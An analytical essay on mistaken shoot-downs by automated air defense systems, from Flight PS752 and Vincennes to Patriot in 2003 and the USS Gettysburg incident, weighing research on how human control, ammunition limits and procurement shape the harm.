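The misalignment rotated the radar picture but did not change the target's distance, height, speed or rate of climb. So it helps explain why the operator was suspicious of the track, but it cannot explain why the operator mistook a slow, climbing object for a cruise missile.

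### What could have corrected the mistake

The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims lists several differences between the airliner and a cruise missile. The airliner was flying at about half the speed of a cruise missile and returned a much stronger radar echo. It was also climbing steadily towards 2,500 meters, while cruise missiles stay low to avoid radar detection. The families consider it inconceivable that a trained operator could have confused the two, and they do not accept that the shoot-down was an accident.

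These differences show only that the operator could have known better. The crew of Vincennes had the correct altitude on several consoles and still believed that a climbing airliner was descending. The Tor-M1 also may not have displayed the evidence clearly. Experts told the Government of Canada's team that such screens typically show an unidentified object as a plain icon, whatever its size, and the team did not know how precisely this vehicle indicated altitude. The team's report is slightly inconsistent on this point, since the team writes in one passage that a properly used Tor-M1 should let its operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile, and in another that the system cannot easily do this by itself.

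The airliner's transponder was working, but the vehicle may have been unable to read its reply, because Russian IFF equipment sends queries in a different radio band from the one civilian transponders use. The Canadian team could not establish whether this vehicle had IFF at all. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.

The airline timetable would have been a poor guide because the flight was 57 minutes late. A 27-minute delay had already misled the sailor who checked the schedule aboard Vincennes. The military's approval was much better evidence, since its coordination center had cleared this specific flight 19 minutes before the first launch. Iran has never shown that the center told the missile crew about the clearance.

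Comparing a known aircraft's reported bearing with its bearing on the screen would have exposed the alignment error. For example, the coordination center might have reported an airliner at 143° while the vehicle showed it at 250°. Some countries with older missile systems mark civilian air routes on the radar screen by hand. On a misaligned screen, these marks could make a single airliner appear off its route. But a crew that watched several airliners would have seen them all appear off their routes by the same angle, which should have suggested a fault in the system.

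### What the Canadian team accepted and disputed

The Canadian team accepted the main points of Iran's account and found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack. It was much less satisfied with the explanation of how the errors arose.

| Iran's account | The Canadian team's assessment |
|---|---|
| A Tor-M1 fired two missiles about 30 seconds apart | Accepted, with support from video |
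| The airliner was flying normally on its approved route | Accepted |
| The operator mistook it for a hostile target | Likely |
| The system was misaligned by 105° | Likely |
| The operator fired without permission | Nothing known contradicts it |
| A move of 100 meters caused the misalignment | Unexplained |
| The system was on standby until 6:07 | Lacks credibility |
| The operator tried to reach the coordination center | Unconfirmed |
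| The risk to flights leaving Tehran was low | Wrong |

The Canadian team took the 105° misalignment figure from Iran and judged it consistent with the weapon's specifications and the other available information. The team's agreement with Iran makes the figure plausible, but it is not an independent measurement.

Iran's claim that a 100-meter move led to the misalignment is a particularly weak part of its account. A Tor-M1 can drive that far under its own power, and the Canadian team's experts said the crew would not normally need to realign it afterward. A longer journey on a trailer would better explain the misalignment, because crews usually switch the system off for transport and it can then lose its orientation. In that case, the error might date from the vehicle's arrival at midnight, and the crew and its commanders would have had about six hours to find it.

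The Canadian team also objected that Iran had blamed one operator and treated the rest of the military as outside the investigation's scope. The final report does not explain what the other crew members were doing. It does not examine the operator's training or supervision either, although the Canadians had information that the operator might have been a trainer on the system. They thought the next level of command had very likely missed several chances to notice the misalignment.

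The Canadian team partly inferred this last judgment from how a competent military would behave. Iran said its operators had to contact the coordination center to identify targets, so the team reasoned that the crew had very likely called about earlier flights too, but it cites no record of such calls. There may have been none if the communications were already failing or the radar really was on standby. Either would still reflect badly on the commanders, who had placed a missile crew beside an airport without a reliable way to reach it.

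Iran offered two explanations for the lost message, jamming and an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. But it noted that an overloaded network should have affected other missile crews too, and Iran has not reported that it did.

The strongest objection is that Iran left its airspace open, because this doesn't depend on anything that happened inside the vehicle. A missile had brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, so the danger to airliners near a conflict was well known. At 3:40 that morning, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration banned American airlines from Tehran's airspace because of the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification". It did not send the notice to Ukraine's aviation authority. Iran cleared traffic from four air routes near the Iraqi border at about 5:15, more than three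 hours after its missile attack, and gave airlines no formal warning until 9:19.

Iran's investigators nevertheless partly blamed the airline, which they thought should have followed the news on social media. They also reported that the military had redone its risk assessment to include that night's errors and had again found the flight safe to depart. That finding is hard to take seriously, given that a missile had destroyed the flight.

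### A rule that nothing enforced

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization described the launch as the last of four failures. The crew misaligned the system, the operator's message did not get through, the operator misidentified the airliner, and the operator fired without an order. The investigators maintained that the airliner would have survived if any one of these had not happened.

On paper, an operator who could not reach the coordination center was clearly not authorized to fire. Holding fire by default is sensible near an airport, and Patriot's semi-automatic mode has the same default.

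The difference is that a weapon in semi-automatic mode cannot fire until a person authorizes it, whereas the Tor-M1 could fire without authorization from the coordination center. Its operator had a working launch control but no authority to use it, and fired both missiles without any signal from the center. The rule therefore depended on the operator's self-restraint at a moment when the operator believed a missile was heading for Tehran.

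A manufacturer could presumably build a launcher that stays locked until it receives a code from the command post. Such a lock would have prevented both launches on 8 January, because the link was not working. It would also disarm any vehicle whose link the enemy had jammed or whose command post the enemy had bombed. Attackers usually go after air defenses first, so a military has good reason to want vehicles that can fight alone. Iran kept that ability and relied on discipline to prevent its misuse.

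The rule may not have been as strict as Iran says. According to the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims, Hajizadeh said in a 2015 interview that air defense officers could fire at a hostile object without asking the joint headquarters. A former head of that headquarters said that 3,600 defense zones could make their own decisions in a crisis. Iran also had a motive to emphasize the rule after the shoot-down, because doing so shifted blame from the commanders to the operator.

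The Government of Canada's team thought Iran had probably delegated engagement authority further down the chain of command than usual that night, but that the operator was very unlikely to have held it. This seems the most reasonable reading of thin evidence. If the operator did hold it, the shoot-down shows what can happen when nobody restricts a crew, but is much weaker evidence about whether such restrictions work.

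From April 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission for every shot, and none is known to have broken that rule during the invasion of Iraq. But no crew under that rule was ever both sure it was under attack and unable to get an answer. The Iranian operator, who also needed permission to fire, was in that situation and fired without it within 20 seconds.

### How many airliners had already passed

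Neither government has published a count of the flights that came within range of the Tor-M1 before it fired. The Canadian report lists the airport's arrivals and departures, which give an upper limit. The number depends on when the system became active.

| If the system was active from | Earlier departures | Earlier arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight, when the vehicle arrived | 9 | 21 |
| 4:54, when it reportedly moved | 4 | 3 |
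| 6:07, when it reportedly left standby | 0 | 0 |

Some of these flights probably never came within 16 km of the vehicle. The Canadian team wrote that the four departures after 4:54 left the airport on flight paths similar to PS752's. But only two were going to Istanbul, in roughly the same direction as PS752. The other two were bound for Doha and Hong Kong and must have turned south and east at some point.

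Iran's claim about standby therefore matters more than it first seems to. If it is true, PS752 was the first departure that the misaligned radar could have shown, and nobody had an earlier chance to notice the error. If the system was active from 4:54, as the Canadian team thought likely, up to four departing airliners had already crossed the screen from the wrong direction and the crew had let them go. (In automatic mode, a battery with the same error might have fired on some of them too.)

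In that second case, the misalignment was not enough to cause a launch, so something else must have changed by 6:14. The coordination center may have been identifying the earlier flights for the operator until messages stopped getting through. This would fit both Iran's claim of a communications failure and the Canadian belief that the system was active, but no published record confirms it.

### Why the firing stopped

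The operator fired two missiles. If the vehicle was carrying its usual eight, it had six left, so the engagement did not end for lack of missiles. The system registered the second missile as a miss, and its radar later lost the airliner, which was turning back towards the airport. Neither report explains whether the operator chose to stop, received an order to stop, or had no target left.

The operator could probably have prevented either hit. The missiles needed steering commands all the way to the target, and experts told the Canadian team that cutting off guidance at any point before impact would likely have made them miss. The first missile flew for about 17 seconds. The operator believed the target was an enemy, as did the person who could have stopped the Vincennes shoot-down in 1988.

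The pilot of an Iranian airliner descending towards the same airport saw the missiles and reported them to the tower controllers, who seemed surprised. The airliner landed safely at 6:31, and the next departure did not leave until 7:49. The missile crew or its commanders may have realized their mistake by then. The Canadian team was almost certain that senior Guard officers knew immediately what had happened, although Iran kept denying the shoot-down until 10 January.

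### The cases against Iran

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing legal claims against Iran in two forums. Their *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), filed at the International Court of Justice on 4 July, sets out their opening claim.

That case is before the court in The Hague. In January 2024 the four countries also complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. The Council rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction on 17 March 2025, and Iran appealed to the same court (International Court of Justice, 2025). The four countries filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026, which appears to be the latest public step (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

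The families have also won a change to the rules under which Iran investigated its own military's shoot-down. Their website, PS752 Justice, reports that ICAO has amended its accident investigation standards to address conflicts of interest. The amendment takes effect on 23 November 2028.

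## 2016 to 2025: Researchers draw different lessons

Researchers largely agree on what happened in these incidents but draw conflicting lessons. If the crews kept the losses small, militaries should keep a person in the firing sequence. But the crews may have had only nominal control, in which case that person may add very little and something else must have limited the harm. Other researchers look for the cause much earlier, in the decisions of the engineers and officials who designed and bought the weapons.

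### Scharre: how much damage before someone stops it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that people make mistakes and may not notice a malfunction until a weapon has hit the wrong target, but argues that they can still stop it from hitting another. Scharre therefore compares weapons by their damage potential, which depends on how much harm each mistaken attack does, how fast the weapon attacks, how long people take to stop it, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach.

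Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one is easy to write. Let h be the harm from one mistaken engagement, r the number of engagements per minute, t the minutes until someone stops the weapon, M the number of engagements its ammunition allows, and N the number of possible targets within reach. Then

damage potential = h × (the smallest of r × t, M and N).

Suppose a Patriot fire unit with 32 missiles began shooting at friendly aircraft, firing two missiles a minute, each at a different aircraft. The crew could limit the damage to two aircraft by stopping it after one minute, but after 16 minutes the launchers would be empty and stopping it would make no difference.

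The three explanations for the limited harm concern different parts of this formula. People control t. Ammunition and range set M and much of N. A narrow function affects h and N because it determines what the weapon treats as a target.

Scharre compares four radar-destroying weapons that could all use the same seeker and software, in order to isolate the effect of human approval. Two are real: the American HARM missile and the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a radar and then crashes into it. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base.

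| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before someone stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that needs approval | A person approves each target | Hours | One per approval |
| Drone that needs no approval | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

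All four have the same narrow function, but the damage they could do varies widely. Scharre uses the comparison to argue for human approval. It also counts against the narrow-function explanation, because the fact that a weapon attacks only radars is little guide to how many wrong radars it could destroy.

Scharre also worries that copies of the same system could fail together and cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of 60 fire units has a 1 percent chance of attacking a friendly aircraft on a given day. On average, 0.6 units a day will do so, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, all 60 units will practically never fail on the same day. If the errors come from one software flaw that the same conditions trigger everywhere, all 60 will fail together about one day in 100.

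Scharre thinks people are more varied than automated systems, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This is only partly true, because people who share training and screens also share some errors. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the same software, and several people aboard Vincennes repeated one false label.

Scharre concludes that people kept the Patriot losses of 2003 from turning into "mass fratricide", so he supports the restricted-authority explanation. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might well have repeated the Tornado error, but that the cause of the F/A-18's loss was too rare to recur. His judgment about the F/A-18 looks doubtful if the soldiers who told Riggs about hundreds of false missile tracks were right. An unsupervised Patriot would then have launched far more often, and Scharre's argument would be stronger than he made it.

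The main difficulty is his claim that operators regained control quickly once they saw the system misbehaving, because the crews near Karbala thought they had destroyed a missile.

### Hawley: a crew that cannot supervise

Hawley is much more pessimistic about crews than Scharre is, although he commented on a draft of Scharre's report and Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's.

He argues more generally that automation leaves the operator only the cases the machine handles badly, and less practice at everything. Simulators help only a little, because trainers struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which a crew would have to step in. A more automated weapon can therefore need better-trained people, but the Army cut training and experience as its confidence in Patriot grew.

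Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground", in which the system is too unreliable to run alone and its operators are badly placed to correct its mistakes. Operators who intervene too much during a mass missile attack may let missiles through, so they have to learn when to trust the system, which takes long experience with difficult cases. But Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

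The best objection is that this evidence comes mostly from failures. When an operator correctly refuses to fire, there is usually no wreckage or inquiry, so successful supervision is easy to miss. Riggs, for example, heard only by chance of the officers who checked the data and did not fire on White's companion.

The battery that held fire on 15 supposed missiles is a weaker example of human supervision. Its officers distrusted the system and might have ignored real missiles too, which is closer to switching the weapon off.

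### If supervision was nominal, what limited the harm?

Scharre credits human control with limiting the losses, and Hawley argues that a badly trained crew provides almost no control. The two claims cannot both be true of the same crew at the same moment, because if operators approve whatever the computer recommends, their approval cannot have limited the losses.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a faulty battery keeps presenting false targets, its crew approves each one with probability a, and the first refusal leads the crew to shut the weapon down. With unlimited missiles, the average number of mistaken launches is

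a / (1 − a).

With 32 missiles, a crew that approves half of the false targets makes one mistaken launch on average. A crew that approves 90 percent makes about nine, and one that approves 99 percent makes about 27. At 99 percent, the crew has almost no effect, and the missile supply limits the number of mistaken launches.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if crews become less likely to approve a shot after the first mistake. Scharre's argument requires only that, because he concedes that a person may fail to prevent the first error. He also concedes that a crew with uncritical trust in the machine is in the loop "in name only". Hawley's evidence is mostly about why crews get the first shot wrong.

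For approval to fall, though, someone has to find out that there was a mistake. The crew of the Vincennes was still reporting a destroyed F-14 twenty-five minutes after the launch. In 2003 the people who reacted were mainly commanders away from the consoles, and their first restriction failed within ten days. This is some support for the restricted-authority explanation, but for a version in which restrictions take effect slowly. Commanders who need days to respond can contain a weapon that errs once a week, but not one that errs every minute.

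### Bode and Watts: how nominal control became normal

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) go further than Hawley. They argue that militaries have come to accept nominal control as good enough, and that this could weaken any future treaty on autonomous weapons.

Bode and Watts critique the idea of "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and which many governments and campaigners have since discussed as the basis for a treaty. They divide it into three elements. The technological element covers the weapon's design, including limits on the type of target. The conditional element covers where, when and for how long a force may use the weapon. The decision-making element covers what the operator understands and can do at the moment of firing.

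At least 89 militaries operate air defense systems, and campaigners have generally treated these weapons as acceptable because they operate in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and can be overridden by an operator. Bode and Watts reply that controlled surroundings and the type of target cannot make up for a failure of human control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied the best-known mistaken shoot-downs, including those of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. They concluded that control had become "meaningless" in two senses: operators cannot really deliberate about a target, and each round of automation has left them with less to decide.

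This standard grew out of military practice, without any government announcing it, as militaries responded to accidents by blaming individual operators, upgrading their systems and continuing to use them. A 1987 U.S. law requires an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defense system fires, but nobody has defined what such a decision involves. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its output. They warn that training alone will not achieve this.

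Some of Bode and Watts's cases fit their argument better than others. They stress that operators have only seconds to decide, but the Iranian operator had 43 seconds and Rogers had nearly four minutes, so lack of time does not fully explain the mistakes. Aboard Vincennes, people took every step that turned the airliner into a target, so it is hard to argue that automation had left them too little to decide. Bode and Watts fairly cite that crew as trusting the machine too little, but they are wrong that Aegis showed the airliner descending.

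The claim about acceptance is also hard to test. A catalogue of features can show what a system can do, but not how crews use it day to day. The U.S. military did change its practice after 2003, taking engagement authority away from Patriot units for years. Bode and Watts mention this change but regard it as a tactical adjustment.

Bode and Watts do not ask why the harm stayed limited. If they are right that the operators lacked meaningful control, the restricted-authority explanation is much weaker, at least where it relies on operators. The explanation would then depend on the limits on targets and places, which Bode and Watts consider insufficient for meaningful control. Such limits could still keep the damage small. For example, a weapon with four missiles and a short range cannot destroy many aircraft, even if its operator understands little about how it works.

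### Are such accidents inevitable?

Two older theories of industrial accidents recur in this literature. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before operators can work out what is happening.

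Scharre retells Perrow's standard example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it was closed. Then a relief valve opened, as it should have, and stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

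Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to organize such a system. Its tight coupling calls for central control because small errors spread fast, but its complexity calls for local control because only people close to the problem understand it. Air defense commanders face a similar dilemma when they decide how far down to delegate engagement authority.

High-reliability theory is based on organizations that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centers and aircraft carriers. Its researchers credit constant training, deference to experienced operators, and treating every near miss as a warning. Scharre's best example is the U.S. Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the program began, and has since lost one, which the program had not certified. Scharre doubts that every military operating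 autonomous weapons could match this, and Hawley writes that Patriot units never came close.

The theories conflict less than they seem to. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile them by considering how organizations change over time. In this account, a careful organization can be reliable for years, but its good record then makes people complacent. Their habits drift away from the written procedures until an emergency requires discipline they have lost. Patriot's history between 1991 and 2003 fits this fairly well, except that the software had been misclassifying aircraft from the beginning.

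Scharre and Hawley both call the Patriot losses normal accidents. Scharre points out that the Tornado was shot down only because the computer's classification, the IFF and the human check all failed. But these safeguards were not independent, because the missing IFF reply contributed to the classification and the crew relied on that classification.

Normal accident theory explains why such failures happen better than it explains why they stayed small. The steps within one Patriot engagement are tightly coupled, but one engagement does not cause the next. Destroying the Tornado did not make the battery fire at another aircraft. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Requiring that approval separates the engagements further, but they were already more separate than the failures at Three Mile Island.

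### Ding: the mistake was in the purchase

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, objects that both theories examine organizations that already have a system, years after engineers and procurement officials made most of the decisions affecting safety. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors build to them, and users try the product near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

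Ding describes three ways this process leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing displays because they have not watched anyone use them. They miss dangers that users would have pointed out. And when late tests reveal a problem, the military fields the system anyway. In 1991, Patriot failed to stop a Scud that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer Patriot's computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but had not treated the error as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

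On the Vincennes case, Ding draws on the account of Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. In the 1970s he argued for a display showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, and ended up "literally screaming" at his boss. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Aegis went to sea without the display, and Crowe asked for a very similar one after the airliner was shot down.

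Ding compares four cases and looks in each for evidence that favors one theory over the others. Besides Vincennes and Patriot, he uses the 2017 collision near Singapore between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The fourth case, a success, is Kessel Run, a U.S. Air Force software unit that develops its products with constant input from users. It supplied the tool that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

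| Case | Evidence for Ding's theory | Evidence for normal accident theory | Evidence for high-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Aegis lacked the altitude display Jaffe wanted | The airliner's track number changed unexpectedly | The crew had little experience of Aegis under stress |
| Patriot | Known faults stayed in the system | Nearby radars probably created a false track | Inexperienced crews trusted the computer |
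| McCain | Touch screens replaced levers without advice from the Navy's own design experts | Crew could control the two propellers from different stations | The crew was tired and poorly trained |
| Kessel Run | Engineers and users fixed an outage within 12 hours | The operation was complex and rushed, yet succeeded | A 17-day operation left no time for years of learning |

Ding admits that the causes overlap, so he looks for known faults that came from the development process, did not add complexity, and that training could not have fixed. Jaffe's display comes closest to meeting these criteria. Its shortcomings were foreseeable, and training could not have added the missing information to the screen. However, several consoles showed the correct altitude, and a better-trained crew might have read it.

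The Patriot case separates the theories less well. Ding centers his account on IFF problems, but these explain the Tornado's loss better than the F/A-18's. The software's tendency to misclassify aircraft is better evidence, since tests had revealed it before the war. But high-reliability theorists also warn against organizations ignoring their own test results. Ding grants that the false track near Karbala fits normal accident theory. He doubts that more experienced operators would have helped much, which is hard to reconcile with the officers' decision to spare the second jet after examining the data.

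Ding also argues that bad development often creates the complexity and training problems that proponents of the other theories blame. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because evidence for the other theories then also supports his.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. The comparison has three accidents that followed waterfall development and one success that followed a more flexible process, but no accidents under flexible development and no successes under waterfall. Waterfall successes certainly exist, since other Aegis cruisers came out of the same process as Vincennes and did not shoot down airliners. A cause that all these ships shared may have raised the risk on each of them, but it cannot explain why the disaster happened on Vincennes. Kessel Run's tool also scheduled flights rather than firing weapons, and Ding acknowledges that its success covers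 a single mission.

Ding makes a good case that procurement contributed to the loss of the Iranian airliner, and a weaker one that it explains the Patriot shoot-downs better than the older theories do. He supports none of the three explanations for the limited harm, because he explains why accidents happen, not how large they become. But his argument adds to Scharre's worry about copies, since every unit the military buys has any flaw that was in the original design.

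### Williams and Yampolskiy: power and narrowness

Williams and Yampolskiy, computer scientists at the University of Louisville, come closest to the general claim about narrow systems. They begin by saying that the harm AI can do with 2021 technology is limited to the power people put directly under its control. They then quote an earlier work's claim that safety failures of narrow AI matter about as much as ordinary cybersecurity failures, but that those of AGI are fundamentally different.

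The two statements appear together but support different explanations. The quoted view favors narrow function and is close to the reasoning behind Aguirre's lighter rules. The statement about power favors physical limits and restricted authority, because people give a Patriot battery control over a certain number of missiles with a certain range and, in automatic mode, permission to fire. That statement still describes such a weapon well, whether or not it still holds for more general systems.

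The comparison with cybersecurity is the weaker of the two. Williams and Yampolskiy offer no measurement to support it, and cybersecurity failures range from a stolen password to a hospital without power. They also apply the comparison inconsistently. In a passage on autonomous weapons, they warn that a machine built to kill is far more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it breaks down. By that reasoning, narrow weapons and narrow translation programs belong in different classes.

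Scharre describes an incident that is a problem for both statements. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Its satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

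The system's function was even narrower than Patriot's, since it only detected launches and controlled no weapons directly. Its error was dangerous because the people who received its warnings had nuclear weapons and only minutes to decide whether to use them.

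## 2024 to 2026: Friendly aircraft shot down over the Red Sea and Kuwait

Scharre's case for human control depends on what a crew does after its first mistake. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like Vincennes, mistakenly fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18F jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second, fired less than a minute later, narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

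The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who think a superior is making a mistake speak up and persist until someone listens.

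### Why the jets showed up as unknown

Truman's strike group entered the Red Sea on 14 December 2024 to protect shipping from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg rejoined the group four days later, according to Marine Corps Times. Gettysburg ran the group's air and missile defense, while officers on the carrier controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, sees this split as one cause of the accident and thinks one authority should have managed both the defenses and the fighters.

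The two ships also had little practice together. Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a planned ten-day exercise was cut to two days because a refueling ship was unavailable (The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025)).

On the evening of 21 December, jets from the carrier Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The carrier's aviators could not recall anyone from the air defense team of the cruiser Gettysburg attending the rehearsal. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the fighters that would defend the ships. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defense. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this came as a surprise. In the early hours of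 22 December, some fighters, refueling jets and a radar plane were still in the air, but people aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

Three systems could have corrected that belief. The jets carried Mode 5 IFF, an encrypted mode newer than the Mode 4 that performed badly in 2003. They also carried Link 16, a radio data link over which each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets ships and radar planes pool their radar measurements. According to Shukla, Gettysburg deployed with known problems in all three.

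IFF had the worst faults. The watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the incident, and there were five more in the last five hours. Nobody reported these to the strike group, although the group's standing orders called for fully working IFF. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that the screens sometimes showed out-of-date replies or no Mode 5 replies at all, and that the system sometimes failed to match replies with CEC tracks.

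Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, so the outage itself cannot explain them. But investigators also listed a fault in how the ship handled the position and identity messages that Link 16 carries, so even a working link may not have shown the crew which tracks were friendly.

Three more things went wrong shortly before the jets arrived. To land a helicopter safely, Gettysburg's crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. The watch in the control room also changed, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the sailors who took over did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

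A missing IFF reply is evidence against a track being friendly only if the equipment would have displayed a friendly aircraft's reply. Suppose a working IFF displays 95 percent of the replies from friendly aircraft, and enemy missiles never reply. A blank then makes the odds that a track is friendly 20 times lower. If the IFF is displaying no replies, a blank does not change the odds. The new watch treated blanks as evidence that a track was not friendly, even though its IFF was displaying no replies.

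The two jets therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The computer had failed to recognize them as friendly, but the crew made the decision that they were missiles. By contrast, Patriot's software itself labeled the Tornado lost in 2003 as a missile.

### A safeguard that needed the IFF to work

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an early account of the incident in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. If so, Aegis had a safeguard that could block a launch the crew had ordered, but it could not work that night because it depended on the same equipment that had kept the crew from recognizing the jets.

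Eyer adds that at least one operator saw a valid Mode 5 reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, though not insistently enough. These details come from unnamed people, and Eyer published them months before the Navy released its report, but they fit the investigators' conclusion that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down.

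Some coverage of the report oversimplifies the evidence. The Aviationist describes the IFF malfunction but also writes that no mechanical failures contributed. AP (2025) emphasizes that the sailors were badly trained and relied too much on their technology. They did rely on it too much, but the new watch would have found it hard to distrust an IFF that nobody had told them was broken.

Other ships had the same software problem as Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", and another said that the service had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. Many crews were relying on the same flawed software, which is close to what Scharre feared about copies of one system. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting over two years, but the Gettysburg incident is the only known case of one of them shooting down a friendly aircraft.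 The flaw evidently was not enough to cause a shoot-down by itself. On Gettysburg, it coincided with a change of watch, a landing helicopter and a crew that thought there were no friendly aircraft in the sky.

### Two missiles in 40 seconds

Shukla reconstructs the engagement from the Navy's report, and Marine Corps Times describes what happened on the carrier. The times below are in Yemen's time zone.

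| Time on 22 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:51 a.m. | The last of the jets from the strike on Yemen is back on the carrier |
| 2:23 a.m. | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 2:24 a.m. | The cruiser announces by radio that it is engaging, and fires the first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | The cruiser fires the second missile |
| 2:25 a.m. | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labeled a missile |
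| Almost 2:30 a.m. | The strike group's watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

Marine Corps Times puts both launches about a minute later, between 2:25 and 2:26.

Three people on Gettysburg took part in the decision: the officer coordinating the air battle, the tactical action officer and the captain. Investigators held the captain responsible for both shots. The published accounts do not specify the weapons' operating mode. They describe each launch as the captain's decision, made in self-defense, and nothing suggests that Aegis fired on its own.

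The captain had roughly a minute to make the first decision, about as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The leading jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots (about 560 km/h), which is slow for a cruise missile. The second jet, 5 nautical miles behind, was passing 5,000 feet, which is high for a cruise missile. The radar data alone gave some reason for doubt, as they had in 1988 and 2020.

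Real attacks made the crew's belief easier to hold. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around this time. Investigators still called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also thought that people at several levels could have prevented the shots, so the blame did not fall on the captain alone.

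The cruiser gave the aircraft no known warning. The commander of a Navy helicopter who saw the missile told investigators that no warning had preceded it, according to Business Insider. The crew of the helicopter landing on Gettysburg had not heard about the engagement either. The glare of the first launch washed out their night-vision goggles. The ship waved the helicopter off but did not order it to get clear before launching the second missile.

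The pilot and weapon systems officer in the first jet saw the launch and assumed Gettysburg was shooting at a drone. They realized they were the target when the missile turned towards them, and ejected just before it hit.

### Firing unless somebody objects

Gettysburg could act without asking permission because the strike group worked by "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on the commander's general intent unless a superior overrules the action. A weapon in automatic mode likewise fires unless someone stops it, but with a computer in place of the officer.

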